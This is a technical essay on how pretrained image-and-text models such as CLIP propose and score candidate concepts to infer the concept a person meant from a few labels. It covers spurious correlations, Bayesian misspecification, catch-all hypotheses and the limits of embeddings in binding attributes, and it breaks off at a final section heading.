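# Concepts that pretrained models represent poorly, and what this means for guessing what a person meant

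## Asking a pretrained model which concept a person meant

In machine learning, a few labelled examples or a short instruction usually fits several concepts. One way to find the intended concept, the one the person had in mind, is to have a pretrained model list the concepts that the examples could stand for and ask the person which is right. A pretrained model is a network that has already learned from a very large collection of images or text. This method works only if the intended concept is on the list, which depends on which concepts the model represents and how well.

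The standard illustration is an apocryphal story in which an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests. The network does perfectly, then fails in the field, because all the photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects the story's many versions and shows that they contradict one another. In some the cause is the weather, in others the time of day, and in one the way the film was developed. According to the essay, the story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the 1960s.

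Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated the tank story with real images. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image-and-text model, to distinguish pictures of tanks on bright days from pictures of forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training images perfectly, but it had learned to detect brightness. On unlabelled images without the same bias, it ranked more empty forests than tanks at the "tank" end. Their method then produced another classifier that also fitted the labels but detected tanks. The two images on which the classifiers differed most were enough to show a person which was which. The post is good evidence that the failure is easy to produce, but it gives no accuracy figures or technical details (a reply to a reader refers to a forthcoming paper), so it is weak evidence about how reliably the method repairs the failure.

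### Why the labels leave the concept open

In the rebuilt tank set, "contains a tank" and "is bright" give the same answer on every labelled image, so even careful labelling of those images can't separate them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), which studies methods for this problem, measures the overlap with a spurious ratio, the share of data points on which an unwanted hypothesis agrees with the true labelling. The rebuilt tank set was designed to have a ratio of 1, which is a complete spurious correlation.

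Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put the point more generally. Let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the average error of a classifier $f$ on data from a distribution $p$. The classifiers that do almost perfectly on that data form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. All members of the set make nearly identical predictions on data from $p$, so fresh test images from the same source cannot choose among them. (In the legend the researchers do the responsible thing and lock half of their photographs in a vault for testing. The network passes.) Ordinary training returns one member of the set, usually the one that relies on the most salient feature, and gives no sign that there were others.

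Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of carrying the right concept over to new data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as producing a classifier that reproduces the desired concept on a new distribution, given labels from the old distribution only and unlabelled inputs from the new one.

This kind of ambiguity is easy to confuse with novelty. As Armstrong says in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a car in a colour that no training image contained is plainly still a car. A picture of a tank on a dull day contains little that is unfamiliar, because tanks and dull forests were both in the training set, but the tank concept and the brightness concept give opposite answers for it. A detector for unusual inputs could therefore flag the car and miss the tank. Daniels and colleagues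 warn of cases like the car, noting that all the candidate concepts may still agree on examples from a new domain.

Querying the person about borderline cases in the usual way doesn't help either. A learner that has settled on brightness will query pictures of medium brightness, and the answers will give it a more exact threshold for the wrong concept. It should instead detect that more than one reasonable concept would explain the labels, which AI safety writers call inductive ambiguity.

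Many concepts can fit the same labels. Armstrong's example is a set of images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, labelled "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see two features that predict the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, since each stroke of each digit also predicts it. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled data to decide which features matter. If some unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the two digits don't always match, and the learner must keep both features. I would add that if two concepts always match in the unlabelled data, the learner will therefore keep them merged, however different they are to the person who gave the labels.

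### List, score, find disagreements, ask

With a pretrained model the remedy has four steps, here applied to the tanks.

1. A model receives the labelled images and puts forward concepts that might explain the labels: "contains a tank", "taken in sunlight", "contains a person". This model is the proposer, and its output is the candidate list.
2. A scorer, which may or may not be the same model, judges whether each labelled image fits each candidate. "Contains a person" contradicts the labels and drops out. The other two survive.
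3. The scorer then goes through unlabelled images and picks out those on which the survivors disagree, such as a tank at dusk or an empty clearing in full sun.
4. The person labels one or two of these images, or simply reads the surviving candidates and chooses.

Current systems implement parts of this. The method in *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) has a model propose up to five rules, checks each rule on every labelled image and keeps the best. It breaks ties by choosing the rule that came earlier in the list, although ties are when the last two steps are needed. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) focuses on asking users. It shows them borderline images, collects short reasons such as "too much cream in this salad", and rewrites the written definition of the concept to match. Its users begin with a concept they can already name, so their answers mostly settle the concept's boundary.

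### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee and colleagues had carried out the same plan in 2022 without any words. Their running example is a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand, which fits both "cow or camel" and "grass or sand". They train one network with a shared body and several output layers, or heads, and each head is a candidate. Every head has to fit the labels. On unlabelled images, the training also penalises the mutual information between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ of each pair of heads:

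$$\mathcal{L}_{MI}(f_i, f_j) = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

The right-hand side measures how far the pair of predictions is from statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not ensure that the heads use different features, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature.

For example, suppose the unlabelled images contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head then give each of the four possible pairs of answers a quarter of the time, as independence predicts (½ × ½), so the penalty is zero. Two background heads give only two of the four pairs, half the time each, so the penalty is log 2. The penalty is also log 2 if one of them always gives the opposite answer to the other. A further optional term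 keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, which stops any head from giving every image the same answer.

To choose among the heads, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by the total distance between the heads' predictions, get labels for the top few, and keep the head that is most accurate on them. In the cows and camels example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose the head.

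They tested this on a version of Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, in which every training image of a waterbird has a water background and every landbird a land background. On the combination of bird and background where each method did worst, their method reached 82.4% accuracy, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Adding the same choosing step to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because labels for disputed images help little if no candidate has learned to recognize the bird. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with a weaker correlation, their method reached 55.0% on the worst group and a competing method reached 81.1%, although the competing method needed extra group labels for tuning and fell to 40.6% without them.

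The independence penalty also assumes that the concepts are unrelated in the unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the share of new inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree. Across six datasets, they found that Diversify and Disambiguate did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and worse at higher or lower rates. Real collections may have a much lower rate, for example if they contain very few desert cows. Their own method, ACE, needs only a lower bound on the rate. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the inputs where they already disagree most, and leaves the rest alone. It did well when the bound was correct and fairly tight, but poorly when the true rate fell below the bound. They also concede that heads can fit the labels while differing on unrelated features, in which case the list of candidates is diverse but doesn't include the intended concept.

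### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

The heads in these methods have no names, so a person has to work out from the disputed images what each one responds to. A model that connects pictures with language can supply the names, and much of the research on what such models represent is about CLIP.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Models of this design are dual encoders: image and text meet only when their two embeddings are compared. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs ($N$ was 32,768), and the task is to predict which text belongs to which image. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the embeddings of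 image $i$ and text $j$, scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

Its first term is small when each image is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when each text is closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns during training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

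Before any comparison, the image encoder pools the features of many image patches into one embedding. Some versions of CLIP use a learned weighting of the patches instead of a plain average. The text encoder similarly compresses a whole caption into the features at its final position.

To classify an image, CLIP needs only the names of the classes. Its text encoder embeds each name, and CLIP picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Wording matters, because "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand object categories, by putting "A photo of a" before each label. With this and other refinements, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Text scoring means judging whether an image fits a description by the similarity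 of their embeddings, and the second and third steps of the procedure use it too.

Another way to read CLIP is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen embeddings to test what information they hold. Radford and colleagues found that text prompts did as well on average as a probe trained on four examples per class. Their explanation, which also applies to the tanks, is that a phrase specifies a concept directly, while a few examples fit many hypotheses. On most datasets, though, prompts were 10 to 25 points behind a probe trained on all the available labels. Part of that gap is presumably information that the embedding holds but the phrase doesn't pick out. The gap also reflects the probe learning patterns specific to one dataset. Fitting a probe to ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on other collections of the same kinds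 of object.

CLIP cannot generate text. *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023), a survey, groups vision models that take text prompts by training objective into contrastive models such as CLIP, generative models and hybrids. A generative vision-language model takes an image and text together and answers in text, so it can suggest what a set of pictures has in common or answer a question about one of them. It typically works from many patch features rather than a single embedding of the image. Radford and colleagues first tried a model that predicted captions word by word, but abandoned it because it learned to recognise ImageNet classes far more slowly for the same computation. A text-only language model can propose concepts from an instruction or from written descriptions of the images, but another model has to process the images themselves.

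### Naming a candidate and judging which images fit it

The procedure therefore requires two separate abilities, which developers commonly take from different models. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this practice for classifiers that predict labels through named concepts. A language model supplies the names. Developers then use embedding similarity, an object detector with a threshold, or yes/no questions to a generative vision-language model to decide which images each name applies to.

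A system may be able to propose a concept but not score it accurately, or score it but not propose it. A language model can easily produce the phrase "camouflaged tank" even if the scorer can't tell such a tank from a bush. A scorer may also reliably separate two groups of images by a pattern that the proposer has no phrase for. *What Makes a Gavagai?* allows for this with photographs of animal species, which are hard to tell apart in words, by using cropped parts of the images as candidates instead of sentences. Most of the documented weaknesses of CLIP concern scoring, and tests of newer models as proposers are a separate, more recent line of work. If the scorer misjudges the intended concept on the labelled images, the second step removes it from the list, so the person can't choose it, just as if the proposer had never named it.

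## What happens when the intended concept is missing or mixed with another

Four faults can keep a person from getting the concept they meant. The model may hold no information about the concept. The scorer may be unable to read the information the model holds. The model may represent the concept mixed with another one. Finally, the models may represent every part of the concept, but the system may have no way to combine the parts in one candidate. Researchers have mostly studied these faults in the models, so we have to infer which step of the procedure each fault breaks, often with simple arithmetic.

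### Four faults

Take a person who means "mug left of laptop" and labels photographs of desks accordingly.

The concept is absent if the representation holds no information about it. If an image encoder gave a desk and its mirror image the same embedding, every scorer that works from the embedding would give both pictures the same score, whatever phrase or probe it used. A proposer using the same encoder would have no basis for naming the concept. A separate language model could still put "mug left of laptop" on the list, but the scoring step would almost certainly remove it, because scores unrelated to the concept contradict about half of the labels. With 20 labels, such scores contradict three or fewer only about once in 780 tries. The person then sees a list without their concept, and if they type it in themselves, the system reports that the phrase contradicts their labels.

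To the person, an unreachable concept looks the same as an absent one, although the embeddings contain the information. A probe trained on the embeddings could separate the two kinds of desk, but the scorer compares each image with the embedding of a phrase, and that embedding's direction doesn't separate them well. To tell whether a concept is absent or unreachable, a developer needs more labels than the person has supplied. Embeddings typically have several hundred dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 20 images, including a random one. The probe is evidence only if it also succeeds on new images. The result also depends on which features the probe uses. Patch features may still hold a distinction that pooling has removed, in which case the concept is absent from the embedding but only unreachable in the network as a whole.

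When the intended concept is entangled with another, its name still appears on the list, and the scoring step keeps it because it fits the labels. But the scorer responds partly to something else that happens to occur with the concept in the labelled images. The person chooses the right name and discovers only later, if at all, that the scorer makes errors on one particular kind of image.

Sometimes the form of the candidates is restricted. A proposer may produce only single nouns and adjectives, or a classifier may use only weighted sums of named concepts. "Contains a mug" and "contains a laptop" then both appear on the list, but both are true of every photograph, so no weighted sum of them separates the positive desks from the negative ones. The person sees a list of true descriptions, none of which is what they meant. A better image encoder would not fix this, because the failure is in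 the proposing step.

A proposer can also leave out a concept that it represents and could easily express. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark for listing all the hypotheses that fit some observations, found that two leading models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered only 60–70% of them. Models fell short mostly by repeating earlier hypotheses. Methods that revise a single hypothesis can also get stuck. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), which applies Bayesian inference to rules written in English, the correct rule for one task was that a sequence of four integers contains a zero. A comparison method that kept revising one rule ended with a rule about two identical, non-adjacent integers and had a test accuracy of 36.7%.

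People have trouble noticing such omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that a reviewer can read a wrong entry and challenge it, but has to make the list themselves to find a missing one.

### Twenty desks and three wrong candidates

Suppose all 20 of the person's photographs show a mug and a laptop on an indoor desk. The person labels the ten with the mug on the left positive and the other ten negative. The candidate list includes "contains a mug", "indoors" and "bright scene". "Contains a mug" and "indoors" are true of every photograph, so each contradicts the ten negative labels. The person happened to take most of the positive photographs in daylight, so "bright scene" contradicts only three labels.

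A system has to allow for mistaken labels, and this one assumes that 10% are wrong. A candidate that contradicts $e$ of the 20 labels then has likelihood

$$0.9^{\,20-e}\cdot 0.1^{\,e} = 0.9^{20}\cdot 9^{-e}$$

so each error divides the likelihood by 9. Brightness makes seven fewer errors than either of the others and is therefore $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, times as likely as each. From equal priors, it receives more than 0.999999 of the posterior probability.

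The system might also check whether brightness fits the labels well enough on its own, without comparing it to other candidates. With a 10% noise rate, it should expect two errors in 20 labels, and three or more occur with probability 0.32, so brightness passes with its three errors. But the labels do contain strong evidence against brightness. If "mug left of laptop" had been on the list and made no errors, it would have been $9^3$, or 729, times as likely as brightness. The system can't use that evidence because the comparison requires a candidate that isn't on the list.

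The noise allowance hides the problem. A system that assumed perfect labels would have eliminated all three candidates, and the person would have seen an empty list. With an assumed noise rate of 2%, three or more errors would have had a probability of 0.007, low enough to signal a problem. But people mislabel images and scorers misjudge them, so allowing for little or no noise would often eliminate the correct concept too.

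A longer list of proposed features doesn't necessarily help. A feature that is true of half of all images and unrelated to the labels has a one-in-780 chance of making three errors or fewer, the same as random scores. A list of a thousand such features would on average include about one that did as well as brightness.

New photographs could expose the error if their lighting was unrelated to the mug's position, for example if someone switched the lamp on and off at random. On ten such photographs, predicting from brightness should give about five errors, while noise at the assumed rate would produce five or more with a probability of only 0.0016. The test can still miss the error, because predicting from brightness gives at least five errors in 62% of such sets and at least four (probability 0.013 from noise alone) in 83%.

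Even then, the posterior does not reveal the problem, because "contains a mug" and "indoors" also make about five errors on the ten new images, so the ratios between the candidates stay roughly the same. The problem shows up only when brightness's errors are compared with the error rate it was supposed to have. A procedure that stops at high confidence would end before collecting the ten images. Brightness reaches a posterior probability of 99.7% once it leads both rivals by three labels, which takes about nine labels on average.

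### Where the posterior goes when every candidate is wrong

Statisticians call this situation misspecification: the true hypothesis is not in the set under consideration. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a Bayesian learner in that position as data accumulate. The posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, where the measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

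$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

This is the average amount per observation by which the log-probability under the true distribution $P$ exceeds that under the candidate $Q$. It is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, states the result for a finite list. Let the observations be independent draws from the true distribution $f_{\theta^*}$, and let $A$ be the set of candidates $\theta$ that have positive prior probability and the smallest $D(f_{\theta^*}\|f_\theta)$. Then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of $A$ tends to 1. The reason is visible with two candidates, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ has prior probability $\pi$. After $t$ observations the probability of $a$ is approximately

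$$\left(1+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,e^{-t\,(D_b-D_a)}\right)^{-1}$$

where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the two divergences from the truth. If $a$ is closer, the exponential term shrinks to nothing. The truth appears only through the divergences, so it doesn't have to be on the list. In the example in the notes, the true distribution gives one of two signals with probability 2/3, and the learner considers only 4/5 and 1/2. The value 4/5 is slightly closer in this sense, so the learner becomes certain of it.

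For labels with a noise rate $\varepsilon$, the formula takes a simple form. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the long-run shares of labels that the two candidates contradict. Then

$$D_b-D_a=(r_b-r_a)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The closest candidate is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest labels on the kind of images the person is labelling. It need not be similar in meaning to the intended concept. If brightness contradicts 15% of the labels and the other candidates contradict 50%, each new label multiplies the odds in favour of brightness by about 2.2 on average.

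The result holds only if at least one candidate has a finite divergence, which fails in the desk example if the system assumes perfect labels. For infinite sets of candidates, such as all the directions in an embedding space, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) also requires that the prior put enough weight near the closest candidate and that the set not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) gives examples in which prior weight near the closest candidate is not enough by itself. These additional complications don't arise for a short list of phrases.

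Berk showed that if several candidates are equally close, the posterior need not settle on any distribution among them. The desk example has such a tie once lighting is independent of the mug's position, because all three candidates then contradict half of the labels. If half of the new photographs are bright, the lead that brightness gained on the first 20 drifts up or down at random, and typically takes about two hundred more labels to disappear.

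The theorem, as stated in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), also assumes that the learner does not influence the data, which economists call exogenous learning. It therefore does not cover a procedure that chooses which images to ask about. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends the result to learners whose actions affect what they observe. The posterior then concentrates on the candidates that are closest given how often the learner has taken each action, and in some cases the learner's actions never settle down. In the desk example, the choice of questions therefore determines which wrong candidate ends up most probable. Questions about photographs like the first 20 keep favouring brightness however many the person answers.

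Misspecification can be harmless. In another task from *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, the classifier had to separate points by their distance from a centre. The ten surviving rules put the boundary at radii from 0.45 to 0.69, and all of them classified the test points perfectly because the task left a wide gap between the two classes. A list without the exact concept is good enough if it includes a similar one that gives the same answers on the images the person cares about. "Bright scene" isn't good enough, because it gives the same answers as the intended concept only on the 20 photographs that the person labelled.

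### Errors that all the candidates share

After scoring, the procedure looks for images on which the surviving candidates disagree. If the intended concept is on the list and the scorer reads it correctly, this finds every error, because any candidate that gets an image wrong disagrees with the intended concept on that image. If the intended concept is missing, the procedure can miss errors that all the candidates share.

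All three candidates predict a positive label for a bright photograph with the mug on the right, but the person would label it negative. If half of the new photographs are bright and the lighting is unrelated to the mug's position, a quarter of them are like this. A procedure that asks only about images on which the candidates disagree never shows the person any of these photographs.

When the candidates disagree about an image, a single answer can't show that all of them are wrong. On a dark desk, for example, brightness predicts a negative label and the other two candidates predict a positive one, so either answer matches at least one candidate. Showing that all the candidates are wrong takes a series of answers, and someone has to compare each candidate's errors with the assumed noise rate as well as with the other candidates' errors.

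The method of Lee and colleagues only compares the heads with one another, keeping whichever is most accurate on the disputed images. Their bound for this step depends on the number of heads and the gap between the best head and the second best. It covers only finding the best head on the list, however poor that head may be. Lee and colleagues also tried asking about random images and found this less efficient, because many random images are undisputed. But undisputed images are necessary for finding an error that all the heads share.

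When the candidates are simple enough, one can try to cover all of them. In a toy problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads that together spanned the set of straight boundaries consistent with the labels. Nobody can check in the same way whether a list of phrases covers everything a person might mean.

### When a catch-all helps

The obvious fix is to add a catch-all entry, "none of these", to the list of candidate concepts. In a Bayesian model, this entry needs a prior probability and a likelihood. A simple likelihood gives each label a probability of ½, because an unnamed concept could have labelled the images in any possible way.

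For the 20 desks, the catch-all then has likelihood $2^{-20}$, and brightness has a likelihood about 175 times as high. With equal priors on all four entries, brightness gets 99.4% of the posterior, so a procedure that stops when an entry reaches 99% would return the wrong answer. Adding the ten photographs with random lighting, on which brightness makes five errors, raises the catch-all's posterior from 0.6% to about 49%. Ten more with the same result raise it above 99%.

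The catch-all works only if the best wrong candidate fails often enough on the images the person has labelled. By Berk's result, the catch-all takes over only if it is closer to the truth than every other candidate. At an assumed noise rate of 10%, it overtakes a candidate that contradicts more than about 27% of the labels, so a wrong concept that is right 80% of the time will keep beating it however many labels the person gives.

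The lecture notes describe a related effect. A learner is sure that a signal appears with frequency $q$ in the first of two states and $1-q$ in the second, where $q$ is greater than ½. If it then observes an unbroken run of that signal, its belief in the first state tends to certainty, while the probability of the whole sequence under its own assumptions tends to zero. It also becomes surer that the signal will appear with frequency $q$ in the future. If the learner instead puts a small amount of probability on all other frequencies, and the long-run frequency matches neither expected value, it treats the signals as uninformative and its belief stays at the prior. For a person choosing among concepts, that would be a useful response, since it means the labels don't fit any explanation they know. But in the same model, which comes from work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, two learners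 with slightly different expected frequencies never come to agree, however small the extra probability. The results of using a catch-all will probably also depend on design details that are hard to justify.

The prior weight of the catch-all is also hard to set. One could sample the proposer many times and find the share of samples whose suggestion comes up exactly once. This share is the Good-Turing estimate of missing mass, the probability that the next sample will be something new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate. At 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 0.52 with 100 samples, which is nearly useless, and about 0.05 with 10,000. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how often the proposer suggests something new. A concept the proposer never names contributes nothing to it, and a proposer that always gives the same five suggestions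 would have an estimated missing mass of zero.

### The word on the sign

As an example of mixed concepts, suppose a person labels photographs of people holding signs, and the concept they mean is "looks happy". The scorer measures each image along a direction in the embedding space that its text encoder associates with "happy". This direction gives a weight of 0.6 to the facial expression (+1 for a smile, −1 for a frown) and 0.8 to the written word (+1 for "happy", −1 for "sad"). The scorer classifies an image as happy if its score is positive.

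| Expression | Word on the sign | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| smile | "happy" | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |
| smile | "sad" | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | no |
| frown | "happy" | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | no |
| frown | "sad" | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | yes |

The score is right exactly when the face and the word agree. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because a frowning person with a "happy" sign scores higher than a smiling person with a "sad" one. If only 5% of the labelled images contain a conflict, the candidate contradicts about 5% of the labels, which is well within the noise allowance, and a catch-all never overtakes it.

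Looking for disagreements between candidates also fails. Suppose the list also contains "the sign reads 'happy'", and the scorer gets it right. This candidate matches the "happy" direction in every row of the table, so there is no disagreement to ask about. The two differ only on photographs without a sign, where the "happy" score depends on the expression alone and is correct. A person who checks the concept on such photographs will conclude that it works.

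### A precise meaning for "not entangled"

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give conditions under which this kind of mixing doesn't occur. They describe an image by a list of concept values $c=(c_1,\dots,c_k)$, for example a smile and the word "sad". An embedding $z_c$ satisfies the conditions if

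$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\perp(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})\ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

The equation on the left requires the embedding to be a sum of separate vectors, one for each concept. Changing a frown to a smile then moves the embedding by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the sign says. The condition on the right requires the movements for different concepts to be at right angles, so a score measured along the smile movement doesn't change with the word on the sign.

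In the example with the signs, let $a$ be the movement from frown to smile and $b$ the movement from "sad" to "happy", and suppose the embedding is a sum of separate vectors.

- If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the image embedding is not entangled. The phrase "happy" merely points between them, and a probe could read the expression cleanly. Strictly speaking, the concept is then unreachable by text scoring.
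- If they are at an oblique angle, measuring along $a$ also picks up some of the word. A clean direction still exists, the part of $a$ perpendicular to $b$, but finding it takes images in which the face and the word vary separately.
- If they are parallel, no direction separates them, and no linear scorer can read the expression without the word.

Uselis and colleagues proved that the two conditions, a linear and orthogonal embedding, are necessary and sufficient for a demanding kind of generalization. Their proof covers concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with logistic loss. The classifiers see only some of the possible combinations of concepts, but must classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they saw. Uselis and colleagues concede that requiring identical probabilities is an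 idealization.

The theorem's permitted sets contain either more than half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus, for each concept, one more in which only that concept changes. With two concepts, both rules require three of the four combinations. A set in which the face and the word always agree contains only two, so its labels fit either concept and the theorem does not cover it. The same is true of the rebuilt tank photographs. A linear classifier trained on such a set separates the images along $a+b$, the direction between the two groups, even if the embedding is perfectly linear and orthogonal. If the word moves the embedding further than the expression does, the classifier misclassifies every image in which the two conflict.

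Current encoders partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested models from three families: CLIP, SigLIP (a similar dual encoder) and DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of separate concept vectors accounted for about 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation in the part of the embedding that probes use, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The movements for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Encoders that were closer to the linear form also classified unseen combinations more accurately, but this correlation across models doesn't show that making a given encoder more linear would improve it.

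Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concept values does not record which attribute belongs to which object or how objects are related. A desk with the mug on the left and a desk with the mug on the right both have the values "mug" and "laptop", so an encoder could satisfy both conditions for every object in the picture and still give the two desks the same embedding.

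## Four views of how serious the gaps are

Suppose a scorer gives both desks the same score for "mug left of laptop". A developer could replace the scorer, redesign the encoder, wait for a model trained on more data, or plan for a list that sometimes lacks the right entry. Each choice reflects a different view of what went wrong. Researchers who hold the first three views study how well CLIP and similar models match images with captions. They don't study how a person chooses from a list of candidate concepts, so what follows about candidate lists is an inference from their work.

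### The information is there, but the scorer misses it

CLIP often fails to distinguish an image's correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", from the same caption with the colours swapped. The fault could lie in the image encoder, the text encoder or the comparison between their outputs. A matching test can't show which, because it uses all three at once. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) argues that the fault lies in the comparison.

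1. A linear probe can recover which colour goes with which object from the image embeddings alone, and another can do so from the text embeddings alone.
2. Comparing the two kinds of embedding by cosine similarity does little better than guessing.
3. Multiplying the text embeddings by one learned matrix restores most of the matching, although both encoders stay frozen.
4. So both encoders record the pairing of colours and objects, but in directions that don't correspond.

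They suggest this happened because CLIP's training never depended on the pairing, so the two encoders didn't have to represent it the same way.

If they are right, the embeddings contain the intended concept but the scorer fails to use it, and a developer can fix this by changing only the comparison, keeping the encoders and all the stored image embeddings. But someone has to know which kind of concept the scorer gets wrong, because the matrix used in the new comparison is trained on captions with that kind of error. The matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on swapped captions did no better than plain CLIP on a test of spatial relations, and improved only when they added spatial examples.

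Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, make a stronger claim about words for direction. A scorer that treats a caption as an unordered set of words must give "mug left of laptop" and "laptop left of mug" the same score, however well the encoder is trained. A scorer that compares image patches only by a symmetric measure such as distance has the same defect, since the mug is as far from the laptop as the laptop is from the mug. Li and colleagues' own scorer recovers direction from frozen features, without training, by finding the patches that match each noun and comparing their positions. Their proofs don't cover CLIP's ordinary score, which gives the two captions different values but ranks them correctly only about half the time. For that score, they rely on experiments.

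Koishigarina and colleagues found the information in the pooled embedding, while Li and colleagues found it in the patch features. Li and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with the view that pooling destroys information about direction.

### A single embedding cannot hold the concept

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ask what an embedding space could do if its encoders were perfect. They start from requirements that seem hard to reject. A picture of a car should be closer to the word "car" than to the word "ball". Two pictures of cars in different colours should be closer to each other than to a picture of a ball. A red car beside a black ball should not have the same embedding as a black car beside a red ball. For a simplified world of objects and attributes, and with some approximations, they prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity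 meets all these requirements, and they give similar proofs for spatial relations and negation. They conclude that retraining can't help, because the proofs already assume perfect encoders, and that a new scoring rule can't separate embeddings that are identical. Any repair therefore has to stop representing each image or text as a single unit vector.

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) blame pooling, which mixes features from different parts of the image so that the result no longer shows which adjective belonged to which noun. They think this is why a common remedy, training the model to reject deliberately wrong captions, often produces gains that disappear when the wrong captions have a slightly different structure. They also blame long captions, which mention so many things that the individual words are enough to pick out the right image in a batch.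 They instead train the model on short phrases such as "a red couch" and match each phrase with the relevant image patches before pooling.

However, Pham and colleagues' final model still produces one vector per image and uses the ordinary score. Their view is therefore milder than that of Kang and colleagues. They hold that pooling keeps a model from learning the pairing, but that a single vector can represent it if the earlier layers have learned it.

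For the person with the desks, the concept would be missing from the embedding, so the developer would have to score from patch features. Kang and colleagues do this by keeping CLIP's encoders frozen, computing the similarity of every word to every patch, and training a small network on the resulting map.

### The training data were too thin

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, dispute the claim of impossibility and conclude that the dual-encoder design isn't the obstacle. They trained dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes. Once the training set covered enough combinations of attributes and objects, the models could also connect attributes with objects in combinations they hadn't seen. The successful models combined attributes by a simple, roughly multiplicative rule that worked for every object. CLIP's mapping from attributes to embeddings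 seems to differ from one combination to the next, as if it had memorised each one, so its two encoders have no common rule for new combinations.

They also found that the share of combinations needed in training fell as the number of possible combinations grew. That is encouraging, because the real world has a very large number of possible combinations. But all their scenes were synthetic, and they know of no real dataset with the complete set of combinations needed for such a test.

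A broader claim is that gaps of every kind close as data and models improve. Uselis and colleagues tested only a narrower claim, but the broader one is plausible for concepts that are rare in the training data, such as a regional dish. On this view, the developer would treat a missing concept as temporary and switch to a newer model when one appeared.

Progress of this kind is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that when a retrained encoder does better on spatial relations, the original encoder may already have contained the information. The gain may come from newly learned cues, or from the retrained model scoring the more plausible caption higher regardless of the image.

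### No list can be shown to be complete

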